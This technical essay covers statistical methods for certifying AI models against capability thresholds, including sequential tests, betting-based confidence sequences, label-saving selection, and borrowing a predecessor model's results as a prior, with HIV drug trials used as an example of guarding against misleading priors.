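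In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to existing results for 206 vision-language models on a benchmark of about 14,400 examples. They started with 600 examples, added 100 at a time, and stopped when the results met a chosen criterion. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took about 20% of the examples, and getting within 1.5 points took about half.

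One of their experiments resembles certification. They stopped testing a model once they were confident its score was below 60 points, and otherwise continued until they knew the score to within two points. This rule eliminated 86 models early and used 30% of the examples overall, compared with 50% without the 60-point threshold.

They also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. When two models differed by more than two points, the sequential test usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used the entire benchmark without reaching a decision.

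The sequential test identified the better model in 76% of pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples did so in 55%. The comparison is unequal because the sequential test could use up to twelve times as many examples. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed-sample analysis has more statistical power per example. The sequential test's advantage is that it continues when the evidence is still weak.

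### Betting against a claim

A group-sequential design requires the evaluator to plan in advance when to look at the results. Some newer methods drop this requirement and let the evaluator stop at any time, for any reason. They are easiest to understand as a series of bets.

Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and wants to show that a model's success rate is above 50%. Before every run, the gambler bets 40% of the money at even odds that the model will succeed. A success multiplies the money by 1.4 and a failure by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1 if the true rate is 50%, and below 1 if the rate is lower. So if the model's rate is not above 50%, the gambler cannot expect to make money, whatever the stopping rule. A large gain is therefore evidence that the rate is above 50%.

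Statisticians call such a wealth process an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, defines it as a process that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time if the claim under test is true. The claim under test here is that the success rate is 50% or lower. If $K_n$ is the wealth after $n$ runs, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a large gain at any point:

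$$P\left(K_n\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}\text{ for some }n\right)\le\alpha$$

For a 5% error rate, the evaluator certifies the model when the gambler's one dollar has grown to 20. Stopping because the evaluation budget runs out, or running more trials after an unclear result, does not raise the error rate. The only restriction is that the gambler must choose each bet before seeing the result of that trial.

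In this example, the wealth equals Wald's likelihood ratio. The evaluator has dropped the lower boundary and raised the upper one from 16 to 20.

Betting 40% makes the logarithm of the wealth grow fastest if the true rate is 70%. But if the true rate is below about 60.3%, the logarithm falls on average, so a model at 55% would probably never be certified even though it is above the threshold. Evaluators can avoid this by adjusting the bet size to the results so far, as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* does. If results come in related groups, that method places one bet on each group's combined score instead of treating every item as independent.

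### Intervals that stay valid

The same idea gives a range for the success rate. The evaluator bets against each possible rate separately and, after each trial, keeps the rates for which the wealth from those bets is still below $1/\alpha$. These ranges form a confidence sequence. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, contrast it with an ordinary confidence interval, whose coverage holds only at a number of trials chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate after every trial simultaneously, so the evaluator can stop whenever the range is narrow enough or lies entirely on one side of a threshold.

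A simple version spreads the initial dollar evenly over bets suited to every success rate $q$ between 0 and 100%. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the wealth from betting against a rate $p$ is

$$K(p)=\frac{\int_0^1 q^s(1-q)^f\,dq}{p^s(1-p)^f}$$

After seven successes in ten runs, this wealth is below 20 for every rate from about 27% to 96%. The exact interval for a fixed sample of ten was 35% to 93%. The confidence sequence is wider because it must also hold at every other point where the evaluator could have stopped.

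Allowing a certification test to stop early similarly lowers its power unless it allows more runs. The fixed design requires 24 successes in 37 runs, but that result would turn the gambler's dollar into only about $4.20. Reaching $20 on run 37 would take 26 successes. If the model's true success rate is 70%, the gambler reaches $20 within 37 runs about 64% of the time, whereas the fixed test has 81% power. Raising the maximum to about 55 runs restores the power to 80%, and tests of such a model would then end after about 32 runs on average.

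An evaluator who can commit to a number of runs and has no reason to stop early should therefore use the fixed test. If the budget is uncertain or the model may be far above the threshold, the option to stop early can be worth the sequential test's larger maximum number of runs.

A separate guarantee for each type of task takes many more trials than a guarantee for the overall average. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one confidence sequence for the average with separate sequences for $J$ equally important groups. In a simple symmetric case, combining the separate sequences gives a range for the average that is at least $\sqrt{J}$ times as wide, so a verdict on the average takes roughly $J$ times as many trials, or about five times as many for five kinds of hacking task. An evaluator who only needs a verdict on the average should pool the results.

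### Savings in label costs

Methods such as CELEUS reduce the number of trials further by choosing which items to score. CELEUS is designed for evaluators who already have the model's answers but need people to judge whether they are correct. A smaller language model first estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong. People then judge mainly the answers for which that estimate is likely to be least accurate, and the method corrects for the uneven selection.

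The aim in experiments on three benchmarks was a 95% range no more than five percentage points wide. The comparison method was an e-process that selects answers at random.

| Benchmark | Answers available | Labels needed with random selection | Labels needed with CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

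CELEUS reduced the number of labels by 54% to 62%. But a fixed random sample of about 1,540 labels is enough for a textbook confidence interval five percentage points wide, whatever the success rate. The experiments therefore show that CELEUS lets a test that can stop at any time use fewer labels, but they don't show that it needs fewer than a fixed sample. CELEUS also doesn't help with expensive agent runs, because it requires the model's output on every item before labelling starts.

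*Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of questions the model has to answer. It sorts questions into groups within which the model seems to perform similarly, then picks the next question from the group that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. If a model gets nearly every question in one group right and nearly every question in another wrong, a few questions from each are enough to estimate its average score.

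With GPT-4o, the method needed 30% to 40% fewer questions on MMLU and the mathematics benchmark MATH when the allowed error was 1.5 times the full benchmark's error. On AlpacaEval, which compares written answers, it needed about 10% fewer. When the allowed error was equal to the full benchmark's, the reduction on MMLU and MATH fell to 5% to 10%.

The comparison was with an evaluator who always uses every question, but that evaluator could also have taken a smaller random sample. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the allowed error, so by the same formula a fixed sample of 44% of the questions would save 56% and give an error 1.5 times as large. With Wang and colleagues' method, unlike a fixed sample, the evaluator need not choose the precision in advance.

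Cer-Eval's proof assumes that the groups are fixed beforehand, but the method forms them from the same results it uses to calculate the interval, so the proof does not guarantee the interval's error rate. *CELEUS* reports 50,000 simulated evaluations of a case designed to expose this weakness. When Cer-Eval stopped, its 95% interval missed the true value in 16.1% of evaluations, compared with 2% to 3% for the e-process methods. Wang and colleagues had found no misses in their own experiments with Cer-Eval. An evaluator should therefore simulate the whole procedure, including how it chooses items, on models with known success rates before relying on its stated error rate.

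### Spending attempts where they matter

When a model attempts each task several times, the evaluator can also decide which task to repeat next. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use this to estimate how many prompts in a benchmark have a success rate above some level $\nu$. They give each prompt its own Beta posterior. If $\gamma_m$ is the posterior probability that prompt $m$ is at or below the level, the variance of the count is

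$$\sum_m\gamma_m(1-\gamma_m)$$

A prompt with a 50% chance of being above the level adds 0.25 to this sum, and one with a 99% chance adds only 0.01. The method always runs the prompt whose next result should reduce the sum most. The comparison method gives every prompt the same number of attempts.

Adaptive selection was tested with GPT-5.4 mini on 15 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and with GPT-5.4 nano on 27 GAIA questions that involve searching the web. With the level at 90%, it needed 43% to 44% fewer attempts than equal allocation. On GAIA, an average of about 8 attempts per question gave the same accuracy as 14 with equal allocation.

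The method saved no attempts on JailbreakBench when the goal was to determine whether GPT-4o mini refused each of 100 harmful requests more than 95% of the time. The model refused nearly all the requests almost every time, but even for a request that it always refuses, an exact test needs 59 refusals in a row to show that the rate is above 95%. Almost every request therefore needed a similarly long series of attempts, and the method could rarely finish with one early and move its remaining attempts to another. With the threshold at 80%, 14 refusals in a row are enough. The method could then finish quickly with most requests and concentrate on the uncertain ones, which saved 54% of the attempts. At lower thresholds it saved up to 84%.

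In these experiments, accuracy means closeness to the posterior that the evaluator would have after using all the stored attempts. The two agent benchmarks had only 20 stored attempts per task. On GAIA, after ten attempts per question, equal allocation had 3.4 times the error of adaptive selection by this measure, but only 1.1 times the error when compared against a simple count of the questions whose observed success rate was above 90%. That count is itself noisy with 20 attempts, so the real advantage of adaptive selection is uncertain.

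Kher and colleagues also estimate how many questions an agent answers reliably, whereas the running example uses the average success rate. On GAIA, a single attempt per question produced 17 successes out of 27, but the most likely number of questions with a success rate above 90% was six. That number helps in judging how reliable an agent is, but it doesn't show whether the agent's average success rate is above 50%.

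Adaptive selection doesn't always help with averages either. Hsu and Shekhar chose questions using older models' records, and found that picking them uniformly at random was sometimes better.

### Models close to the threshold

The evidence largely supports a common objection to sequential tests, that their savings are averages and come mostly from models whose status was never in much doubt. In the running example, the average length of Wald's test rises from 18 runs at a true rate of 50% to 30 at 60%, and Arviv and colleagues' test saved nothing on most pairs of nearly equal models. Wang and colleagues point out that a threshold question implicitly determines how precise the estimate must be, because the interval has to be narrower than the distance between the model's rate and the threshold.

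Sequential tests can still be shorter than fixed ones when the margin is small. The fixed design needed 620 runs to detect a model at 55%. Wald's test with the same targets takes about 380 runs on average if the true rate is 55% and about 270 if it is 50%. The average is highest, at roughly 430, when the true rate is about 52.5%. However, a single test can take more than 620 runs.

The objection matters less when an evaluator tests many models. A company that screens dozens of checkpoints can use the runs it saves on the clear cases for the difficult ones, so its total number of runs depends on the average per checkpoint. An evaluator with one model and a fixed release date has no savings from other models to use, so it has to plan for the maximum.

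## An earlier model's results used as a prior

Sequential tests can end an evaluation early, but they don't use anything learned before it began. An evaluator testing a new version of a model often has the old version's results on the same tasks and can use them as the prior for the new version's success rate.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an earlier model's results as a prior to rank language models with fewer trials. It suggests taking the prior from a previous version of the model, from the full-precision original if the model is a compressed copy, or from the base model if it is fine-tuned.

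### Eight synthetic models

The researchers tried the idea in a simulation with eight synthetic models. Each model is a list of 30 success probabilities, one per question, so answering a question is like tossing a biased coin. For model $i$, they drew the probabilities from a Beta($i+3$, $12-i$) distribution. The models' average success rates ran from 30% to 75%.

To imitate a new version of a model, they randomly raised or lowered each of the two parameters by 1, then drew 30 new probabilities. The order of the eight models changed in about 86% of these updates, but on average the old and new orders disagreed on fewer than two of the 28 pairs of models.

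To rank the updated models, the researchers combined $N$ new trials per question from each model with $D$ trials of the original model, giving old and new trials equal weight. They tested values of $D$ from 0 to 16 and ran 50,000 replicates for each combination of $N$ and $D$.

Adding a few old trials made the rankings more accurate when there were few new ones. This advantage faded as new trials accumulated. With 16 old trials per question, the rankings eventually became less accurate than those based on new trials alone.

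A short calculation explains the reversal. Suppose an evaluator pools $m$ old trials with $n$ new ones, the true success rates differ by $\delta$, and a single trial has variance $\sigma^2$ under both models. Pooling reduces random error but pulls the estimate towards the old rate. It lowers the average squared error only if

$$\delta^2<\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the two sets of results. The simulation has 30 questions, so 16 old trials and one new trial per question make 480 old trials and 30 new ones. With those counts, and for a model near 50%, pooling helps if the two versions differ by less than about 9 percentage points. With 16 new trials per question, it helps only if they differ by less than about 3. In half of the updates, the change in parameters alone moves a model's expected average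 by 6.7 points.

Hariri and colleagues' synthetic updates are equally likely to raise or lower a model's success rate, whereas developers release new versions because they expect them to be better. An improvement across all the models does little harm to a ranking. If all eight gained 15 points, the old results would make every estimate too low by the same amount and leave the order unchanged. But a certificate compares one model with a fixed threshold, so the same bias could change whether that model passes.

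In one respect, the simulation makes the old results less informative than they would be in practice. Each update draws new probabilities for all 30 questions, so a question that was hard for the old model is no more likely than any other to be hard for the new one. With real models, many of the questions that are hard for one version are probably also hard for the next.

### Fourteen successes in twenty

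Suppose an evaluator can run only ten trials of a new model and uses its predecessor's results, 14 successes in 20 trials, as a prior. The evaluator certifies the new model if the posterior probability that its success rate exceeds 50% is at least 95%.

Without borrowing, the evaluator starts from the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), and needs eight successes in ten trials. Counting the old trials in full gives a Beta(15, 7) prior. After $s$ successes in ten new trials, the posterior is Beta(15 + $s$, 17 − $s$), which meets the rule if $s$ is at least six. The evaluator can also count each old trial as half a trial, which gives a Beta(8, 4) prior. This is a simple case of a power prior. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of drug-trial methods, explains that a power prior raises the likelihood of the old results to a power between 0 and 1.

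| Weight of the old trials | Successes needed in 10 | Power at a 70% rate | False certification at a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 38% | 5.5% |
| Half | 7 | 65% | 17% |
| Full | 6 | 85% | 38% |

Counting the old results at full weight more than doubles the power, but a model at exactly 50% passes almost seven times as often. An evaluator who ignored the old model and required only six successes would get the same power and false certification rate, because the old results affect the verdict only by lowering the cutoff. If the evaluator tightened the rule until false certification fell back to 5.5%, the cutoff would return to eight and the extra power would disappear. The same limit applies to drug trials.

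The old results meet the rule on their own. Beta(15, 7) gives a 96% probability that the success rate is above 50%, so the evaluator could certify the new model before running it. After the ten new trials, the evaluator would withhold certification only if five or fewer succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 50% would most likely succeed in five, and the evaluator would then estimate its success rate at 62.5%.

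A Bayesian could defend borrowing by pointing out that the 38% applies to a model that is unlikely given the old results. If the success rates of new models followed the Beta(15, 7) distribution, only 4% of them would be at or below 50%, and only 1.4% of the certificates issued at full weight would be false. This defence is sound if the prior is right, but Beta(15, 7) describes what we know from 20 trials about the old model's success rate. Using it unchanged for the new model assumes that the update made no difference, which is often what the evaluator wants to test.

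An evaluator who promises that few certificates will be false can use the error rate averaged over the models likely to be tested. If the promise is instead that a model at the threshold will seldom pass, the evaluator must use the 38% error rate, however rare such models are.

### What an old trial is worth

A prior's effective sample size is the number of new trials that would carry the same weight, usually a + b for a Beta(a, b) prior. The half-weight prior therefore counts as 12 trials and the full-weight prior as 22. The new model's ten trials make up 45% of the total weight with the half-weight prior and 31% with the full-weight prior.

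These figures measure how much weight the evaluator has given the old results, which may be more than they deserve. Their real value depends on how much success rates change from one version to the next. Suppose the changes average zero and have a standard deviation of $\tau$. The average of $m$ old trials then predicts the new model's success rate with a variance of $\sigma^2/m+\tau^2$, whereas $n$ new trials estimate it with a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of new trials that the old ones are worth:

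$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{m}+\dfrac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}}$$

The next table applies this to success rates near 70%.

| Standard deviation of the change between versions | 20 old trials are worth | Unlimited old trials are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 new trials | no limit |
| 5 points | 16 | 84 |
| 10 points | 10 | 21 |
| 20 points | 4 | 5 |

The 20 old trials therefore deserve about half weight if success rates typically change by ten points between versions. If the rates typically change by 20 points, even a thousand trials of the old model are worth about five trials of the new one.

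Estimating $\tau$ from small evaluations is hard. For example, the 30-point gap between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints on The Last Ones has a standard error of about 21 points. A good estimate would require many pairs of successive models, with plenty of trials for each model. The updates between those models would also have to be similar to the one under test.

### Using old results to plan the test

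Old results are safer for choosing the number of trials than for deciding the verdict. The usual calculation looks for enough power at one assumed success rate, such as 70%. Assurance is the power averaged over the prior, so it allows for the chance that the true rate is lower or higher:

$$\text{assurance}=\int_0^1 \text{power}(p)\,\pi(p)\,dp$$

Here $\pi(p)$ is the prior density. If the evaluator requires $c$ successes in $n$ runs and the prior is Beta(a, b), this equals

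$$\sum_{s=c}^{n}\binom{n}{s}\frac{B(a+s,\;b+n-s)}{B(a,b)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For the running example's design of 37 runs with 24 successes needed, the Beta(15, 7) prior gives an assurance of 66%, compared with a power of 81% at a 70% rate. The assurance is lower because the prior puts 55% probability on rates below 70%, where the test is less powerful. At a rate of 60%, for example, the test certifies the model only about a third of the time.

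All three designs in the next table keep false certification below 5% for a model at 50%.

| Runs | Successes needed | Power at a 70% rate | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 15% | 17% |
| 37 | 24 | 81% | 66% |
| 91 | 54 | 99% | 81% |

An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of issuing a certificate, given the old results, therefore needs about 90 runs instead of 37. No number of runs could raise that chance above roughly 96%, because under the prior there is a 4% probability that the model isn't above the threshold.

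The evaluator uses the prior only to choose the number of trials, then judges the new model on its own results alone. If the old model is a poor guide to the new one, the evaluator will run too many trials or too few, but the false certification rate will stay below 5%.

### Why the old model may be a poor guide

New training is the obvious reason two versions of a model would differ. If an evaluator had given ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range the same weight as GPT-6 Astra's own trials, ten successes in ten trials by Astra would have given only a 50% posterior probability that its success rate was above one half.

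If the earlier model's success rate was lower than the new model's, borrowing its results makes a rule-in harder and a false rule-out more likely. Suppose the earlier model succeeded in 6 of 20 trials and the evaluator wants to rule out a success rate of 50% or more. With the old trials at full weight, four or fewer successes in ten new trials would be enough. A new model with a true rate of 70% would then be ruled out in 4.7% of evaluations, about 30 times as often as without borrowing. For dangerous capabilities, a false rule-out is usually the worse mistake, and developers' steady progress makes it more likely.

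Newer models aren't always better, though. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) asked six OpenAI models 50 questions ten times each. The models' success rates ranged from 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 82% for o1, and o3-mini-high did worse than o1, which was released earlier. The researchers describe o3-mini-high as a distilled model, meaning a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one. An evaluator who relies on release dates could easily choose the wrong predecessor for the prior.

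How evaluators run a model can affect its score as much as its training does. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) report in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that different test software can shift the same model's benchmark score by more than five points. A new prompt, an extra tool or a different inference budget (the amount of computation a model may use for each attempt) can have a similar effect. Hariri and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort on questions from HMMT, a mathematics contest. Among 20 entries, it ranked 17th at low effort, third at medium and fourth at high.

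The tasks may have changed too. If AISI repairs the misconfigured router on Zero Energy, the range will be a different task, and an evaluator shouldn't use the models' perfect records on the old version as a prior.

Leaked answers are harder to notice. If benchmark questions and their solutions end up in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Xiao and colleagues rephrased their questions to reduce this risk. If the old model memorised answers, its scores are too high to serve as a prior for the new model's performance on fresh tasks. If only the new model has seen the answers, its own trials are misleading, and borrowing from the old model's results can't reliably correct them.

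Running the old model again with the new tools, prompts and budget would remove some of these differences. But those runs cost money and can't show what the new training changed. The evaluator could often learn more by spending that money on the new model.

### Evidence from real models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an older version's trial results make a good prior for certifying its successor. Hariri and colleagues leave real-world tests of such priors to future work.

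The closest experiment, by much the same group, uses a prior from the same model instead of an older one. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 reasoning models on four mathematics contests of 30 questions each. For the prior, each model answered every question once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The new trials used random sampling, and the reference ranking came from 80 such trials per question.

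The next table shows how the prior affected agreement with the reference ranking when there was one new trial per question. Kendall's tau measures this agreement and is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

| Contest | Change in average agreement | Reduction in its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BrUMO 2025 | +0.049 | 52% |
| AIME 2024 | +0.020 | 42% |
| AIME 2025 | +0.008 | 17% |
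| HMMT 2025 | −0.022 | 16% |

The prior made the rankings steadier on all four contests but less accurate on HMMT, the hardest. The ranking from greedy answers also differed most from the reference ranking there. Across the four contests combined, the prior lowered average agreement from 0.865 to 0.786. A different method of selecting words was enough to make the model's own answers a poor prior. The researchers advise using such a prior only after a small pilot confirms that the two sets of results agree, and otherwise starting from a flat prior.

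A pilot of that kind can't establish whether a single new model performs similarly to the old one. Suppose the old model succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the evaluator runs ten trials of the new one. A new model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed six or more times in 38% of such pilots, and those results would not be unusual for a model with a true rate of 70%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested predictions for new releases, although they worked with whole benchmark scores, not individual trials. For each of 27 models, they used only the scores of models released earlier, plus one, five or ten of the new model's own scores, to predict the rest. The typical model's median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Known scores counted as errors of zero, so part of this improvement is automatic. Models had as few as 21 scores each, in which case ten known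 scores would make up almost half the total.

A median error of about five points may be acceptable for deciding which benchmarks to run, but it is less reassuring for a certificate, since half of the errors are larger. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) also tests its method on models outside the range of earlier models, but it builds the prior from question-level records of many models and estimates a benchmark score instead of testing a threshold.

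Earlier results may be least helpful for the models that most need testing. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, concludes that using earlier models' responses may help less after a large gain in performance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a small evaluation of the new model contributed more to their predictions than adding further old models.

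## Guarding against a misleading prior: historical patients in HIV drug trials

Counting an older model's 14 successes in 20 trials at full weight raised the false certification rate from 5.5% to 38%. Evaluators could still use such results with a guard, which is a rule that limits the influence of old data, preferably by reducing it when the new data conflict with the old. Statisticians who analyse drug trials have developed most of the known guards. They have combined data from earlier and new patients for decades, because patients are expensive and slow to recruit. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) says that some trials, such as those in children, might be impossible without the earlier data.

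Data from two trials of zidovudine (AZT), an early HIV drug, illustrate several ways to guard against a misleading prior. The historical trial, ACTG019, compared AZT with a placebo in people with symptomless HIV and fewer than 500 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimetre of blood. It has complete records for 822 patients. The later trial, ACTG036, made the same comparison in 183 HIV patients with haemophilia. The outcome in both was death, AIDS or AIDS-related complex (a precursor of AIDS).

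*hdbayes* (Alt, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for such analyses, reports the effect of AZT in each trial after adjusting for age, race and CD4 count. Converted to odds ratios, where values below 1 favour AZT, the 95% intervals are 0.26 to 0.85 for the old trial and 0.21 to 3.73 for the new one. The old trial shows a benefit, but the new trial alone is compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm.

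The evidence that the two treatment effects differ is weak, although Alt and colleagues see a disagreement. The old interval lies entirely inside the new one. Judging by the widths of the intervals, if the drug's true effect were the same in both trials, the estimates would still differ by at least this much about 43% of the time. The trials differ more clearly in how strongly a low CD4 count predicts a bad outcome, with a gap that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

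### Checking for prior-data conflict

Prior-data conflict means that the new results would be surprising if the prior were right. George Box proposed a general check in 1980, and Evans and Moshonov developed it further in 2006. The evaluator uses the prior to predict the new results, then checks how far into the tails of the predicted distribution the actual results fall.

For a success rate with a Beta(a, b) prior, the predicted probability of $s$ successes in $n$ new trials is

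$$m(s)=\binom{n}{s}\frac{B(a+s,\;b+n-s)}{B(a,b)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The conflict p-value adds up the probabilities of all results that are no more likely than the observed one:

$$p_{\text{conflict}}=\sum_{t:\,m(t)\le m(s)}m(t)$$

The older model's 14 successes in 20 trials give a Beta(15, 7) prior, which makes seven successes in ten the most likely result. The conflict p-value is 1.0% for two successes, 27% for five and 78% for eight. With a 5% cutoff, the check reports a conflict only if the new model succeeds three times or fewer.

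If the new model's true success rate is 50%, the check catches the 20-point drop in only 17% of evaluations, mainly because the results of ten new trials vary too much. Having 200 old trials at the same success rate instead of 20 wouldn't raise that figure. More new trials alone wouldn't solve the problem either. Even if the evaluator ran the new model without limit and found a rate of exactly 50%, the p-value would be about 6%, because the 20 old trials don't rule out a rate of 50%. With 200 old trials and 100 new ones, the check would catch the drop more than 90% of the time.

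In this example, borrowing in full whenever the check finds no conflict would not prevent any false certificates. Full borrowing certifies the new model with six or more successes, and the check finds a conflict only at three or fewer, so the false certification rate stays at 38%.

### Discounting the old results

Counting each old trial as half a trial amounts to a power prior with a power of one half. Ibrahim and Chen, who introduced the method in 2000, allow any power $a$ between 0 and 1:

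$$\pi(p)\propto L(p;\text{old data})^{a}\,\pi_0(p)$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood and $\pi_0$ is the prior the evaluator would use without the old data. With a flat $\pi_0$ and 14 successes in 20 old trials, the resulting prior is a Beta(1 + 14a, 1 + 6a) distribution, and the old trials count as 20a new ones. A fixed power limits the damage from a bad prior, but it discounts the old results equally whether or not the new ones agree with them.

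The normalised power prior treats $a$ as unknown and estimates it along with the success rate, but one old evaluation and ten new trials contain little information about $a$. Suppose every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first, so the average value of $a$ is 50%. If the new model succeeds in seven of ten trials, in perfect agreement with the old results, the average rises only to 55%. If it succeeds in two, the average falls to about 30%, and the old model's results still count as six trials.

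The commensurate prior gives the old and new data separate parameters and assumes that they are close. For success rates, the parameters are usually log-odds:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}\mid\theta_{\text{old}},\tau\sim\text{Normal}(\theta_{\text{old}},\,1/\tau)$$

The precision $\tau$ controls how tightly the new rate is tied to the old one, and a small $\tau$ leaves it almost free. The analysis estimates $\tau$, starting from a prior that allows for both strong and weak ties. By default, Alt and colleagues put 10% of the probability on a precision near 200 and spread the other 90% over much lower values. For success rates near 70%, the two rates typically differ by about 1.5 percentage points at a precision of 200 and by about 12 points at a precision of 3.

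The meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior extends the idea to several old studies. It treats all the studies, old and new, as draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It then uses the old studies to predict the new one:

$$\pi_{\text{MAP}}(\theta_{\text{new}})=\iint \text{Normal}(\theta_{\text{new}};\mu,\sigma^2)\;\pi(\mu,\sigma\mid\text{old data})\;d\mu\,d\sigma$$

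If the old studies differ a lot, the estimate of $\sigma$ is large and the prior is wide. HiBayES applies the same partial pooling to groups of tasks instead of studies. A single old study can't show how much studies differ, so the analyst's assumption about $\sigma$ determines how much that study influences the new estimate. Alt and colleagues warn against a loose assumption unless there are about ten or more old data sets. An AI evaluator with results from only one predecessor model has the same problem.

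The robust mixture hedges against the possibility that the old data are irrelevant. It gives weight $w$ to a prior based on the old data and the rest to a vague one:

$$\pi_{\text{robust}}=w\,\pi_{\text{old}}+(1-w)\,\pi_{\text{vague}}$$

The new results then update the weight according to how well each component predicted them. If $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{vague}}$ are the probabilities that the two components gave to the observed results, the new weight is

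$$w'=\frac{w\,m_{\text{old}}}{w\,m_{\text{old}}+(1-w)\,m_{\text{vague}}}$$

The posterior is a mixture too, with weight $w'$ on the analysis that borrows in full and the rest on the one that doesn't borrow. In drug trials, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is usually a MAP prior.

### What borrowing does to the HIV result

Alt and colleagues analysed ACTG036 with each of these priors. The next table converts their results to odds ratios.

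| Analysis | Weight on the old trial | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ACTG036 alone | none | 0.21 to 3.73 |
| Power prior | 11%, fixed | 0.20 to 1.81 |
| Robust mixture | 10% before the new data | 0.21 to 1.76 |
| Normalised power prior | 19% on average, estimated | 0.20 to 1.70 |
| Commensurate prior | depends on estimated precision | 0.21 to 1.38 |
| MAP prior | depends on estimated spread | 0.22 to 1.26 |
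| ACTG019 alone | all | 0.26 to 0.85 |

For the fixed power, they chose a weight that makes the old trial count as about 91 patients, half the number in the new trial. The upper limit falls as borrowing increases, while the lower limit hardly moves, so the old patients mainly help to rule out serious harm. On the log-odds scale, the MAP prior narrows the interval about as much as running the trial with 2.8 times as many patients would, and the power prior about as much as 1.7 times as many.

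Every interval that uses the new trial still includes 1, so the old trial's benefit doesn't determine the new trial's result under any of the guards. Pooling the patients gives the old trial much more influence. When Chen and colleagues did this, the interval became narrow and centred near the old trial's estimate, because the old trial, ACTG019, has more than four times as many patients.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the effect as a difference in risk. In the new trial alone, after adjustment, AZT lowered the risk of the outcome by 0.45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 7.1 points to an increase of 6.1. With the normalised power prior, the estimated reduction was 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 8.0 points to an increase of 0.3. The 90% interval excluded zero. Most of this apparent benefit comes from the historical patients.

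Some of the old trial's influence bypassed the power prior. The second analysis averaged over 15 models with different sets of variables, and it used the old trial at full weight to set each model's initial probability. This strongly favoured models that include the treatment. The new data barely distinguished those models from similar ones without the treatment, yet the models that assume no treatment effect ended up with only about 6% of the probability. An analyst who discounts old data in one step has to check whether another step uses them at full weight.

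The choice of prior can also change a verdict. Chen and colleagues combined two trials of interferon for melanoma, a new one with 426 patients and an older one with 262. They compared seven priors under two survival models. Two of the 14 resulting 95% intervals for the benefit after two years excluded zero. An analyst who picked a prior after seeing these results could therefore choose whether to report a significant benefit. Chen and colleagues describe their selection of the best-predicting model and prior as exploratory, and say that a confirmatory analysis would have to specify both beforehand.

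### Old data that differ in more than one way

Two data sets may disagree because the patients differ or because similar patients fare differently now that treatment has improved, and a single weight cannot distinguish these reasons. Analysts can address the first problem by matching patients before borrowing from the old data. Chen and colleagues compared the CD4 counts, ages and races of patients in the two HIV trials and kept the 103 old patients who most resembled the new ones. This matching cannot correct for haemophilia, which was not among the variables, or for changes in care over time. An AI evaluator can similarly restrict the old results to tasks like the new ones, but this won't correct for how new training changed the model.

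Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, examined two groups of patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Models built on the earlier group ranked the later patients well by risk but overestimated how high their risks were. Old results for AI models can likewise be good enough to rank the models but not to judge whether one meets a fixed threshold.

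Huang and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated pairs of old and new data sets. Some pairs differed in their patients, some in their outcomes and some in both. The network learned to estimate the new study's result from summaries of both sets. In the harder simulations with changed outcomes, its bias was up to five times lower than that of the best standard method, and its false positive rate stayed close to the target. The method protects only against the kinds of mismatch included in the simulations, so an evaluator would have to know how AI models change between versions to build a useful training set.

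Another option is to correct the old data before borrowing from them. *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors* (Choi and O'Hagan, 2026) uses a sample of correctly labelled cases to correct priors built from an AI system's predictions. It also shows that if a prior has $\gamma$ times the weight of the new data, a fraction $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ of the prior's error passes into an estimated average. With 20 old trials at full weight and ten new ones, $\gamma$ is 2, so two thirds of the difference between the models ends up in the estimate.

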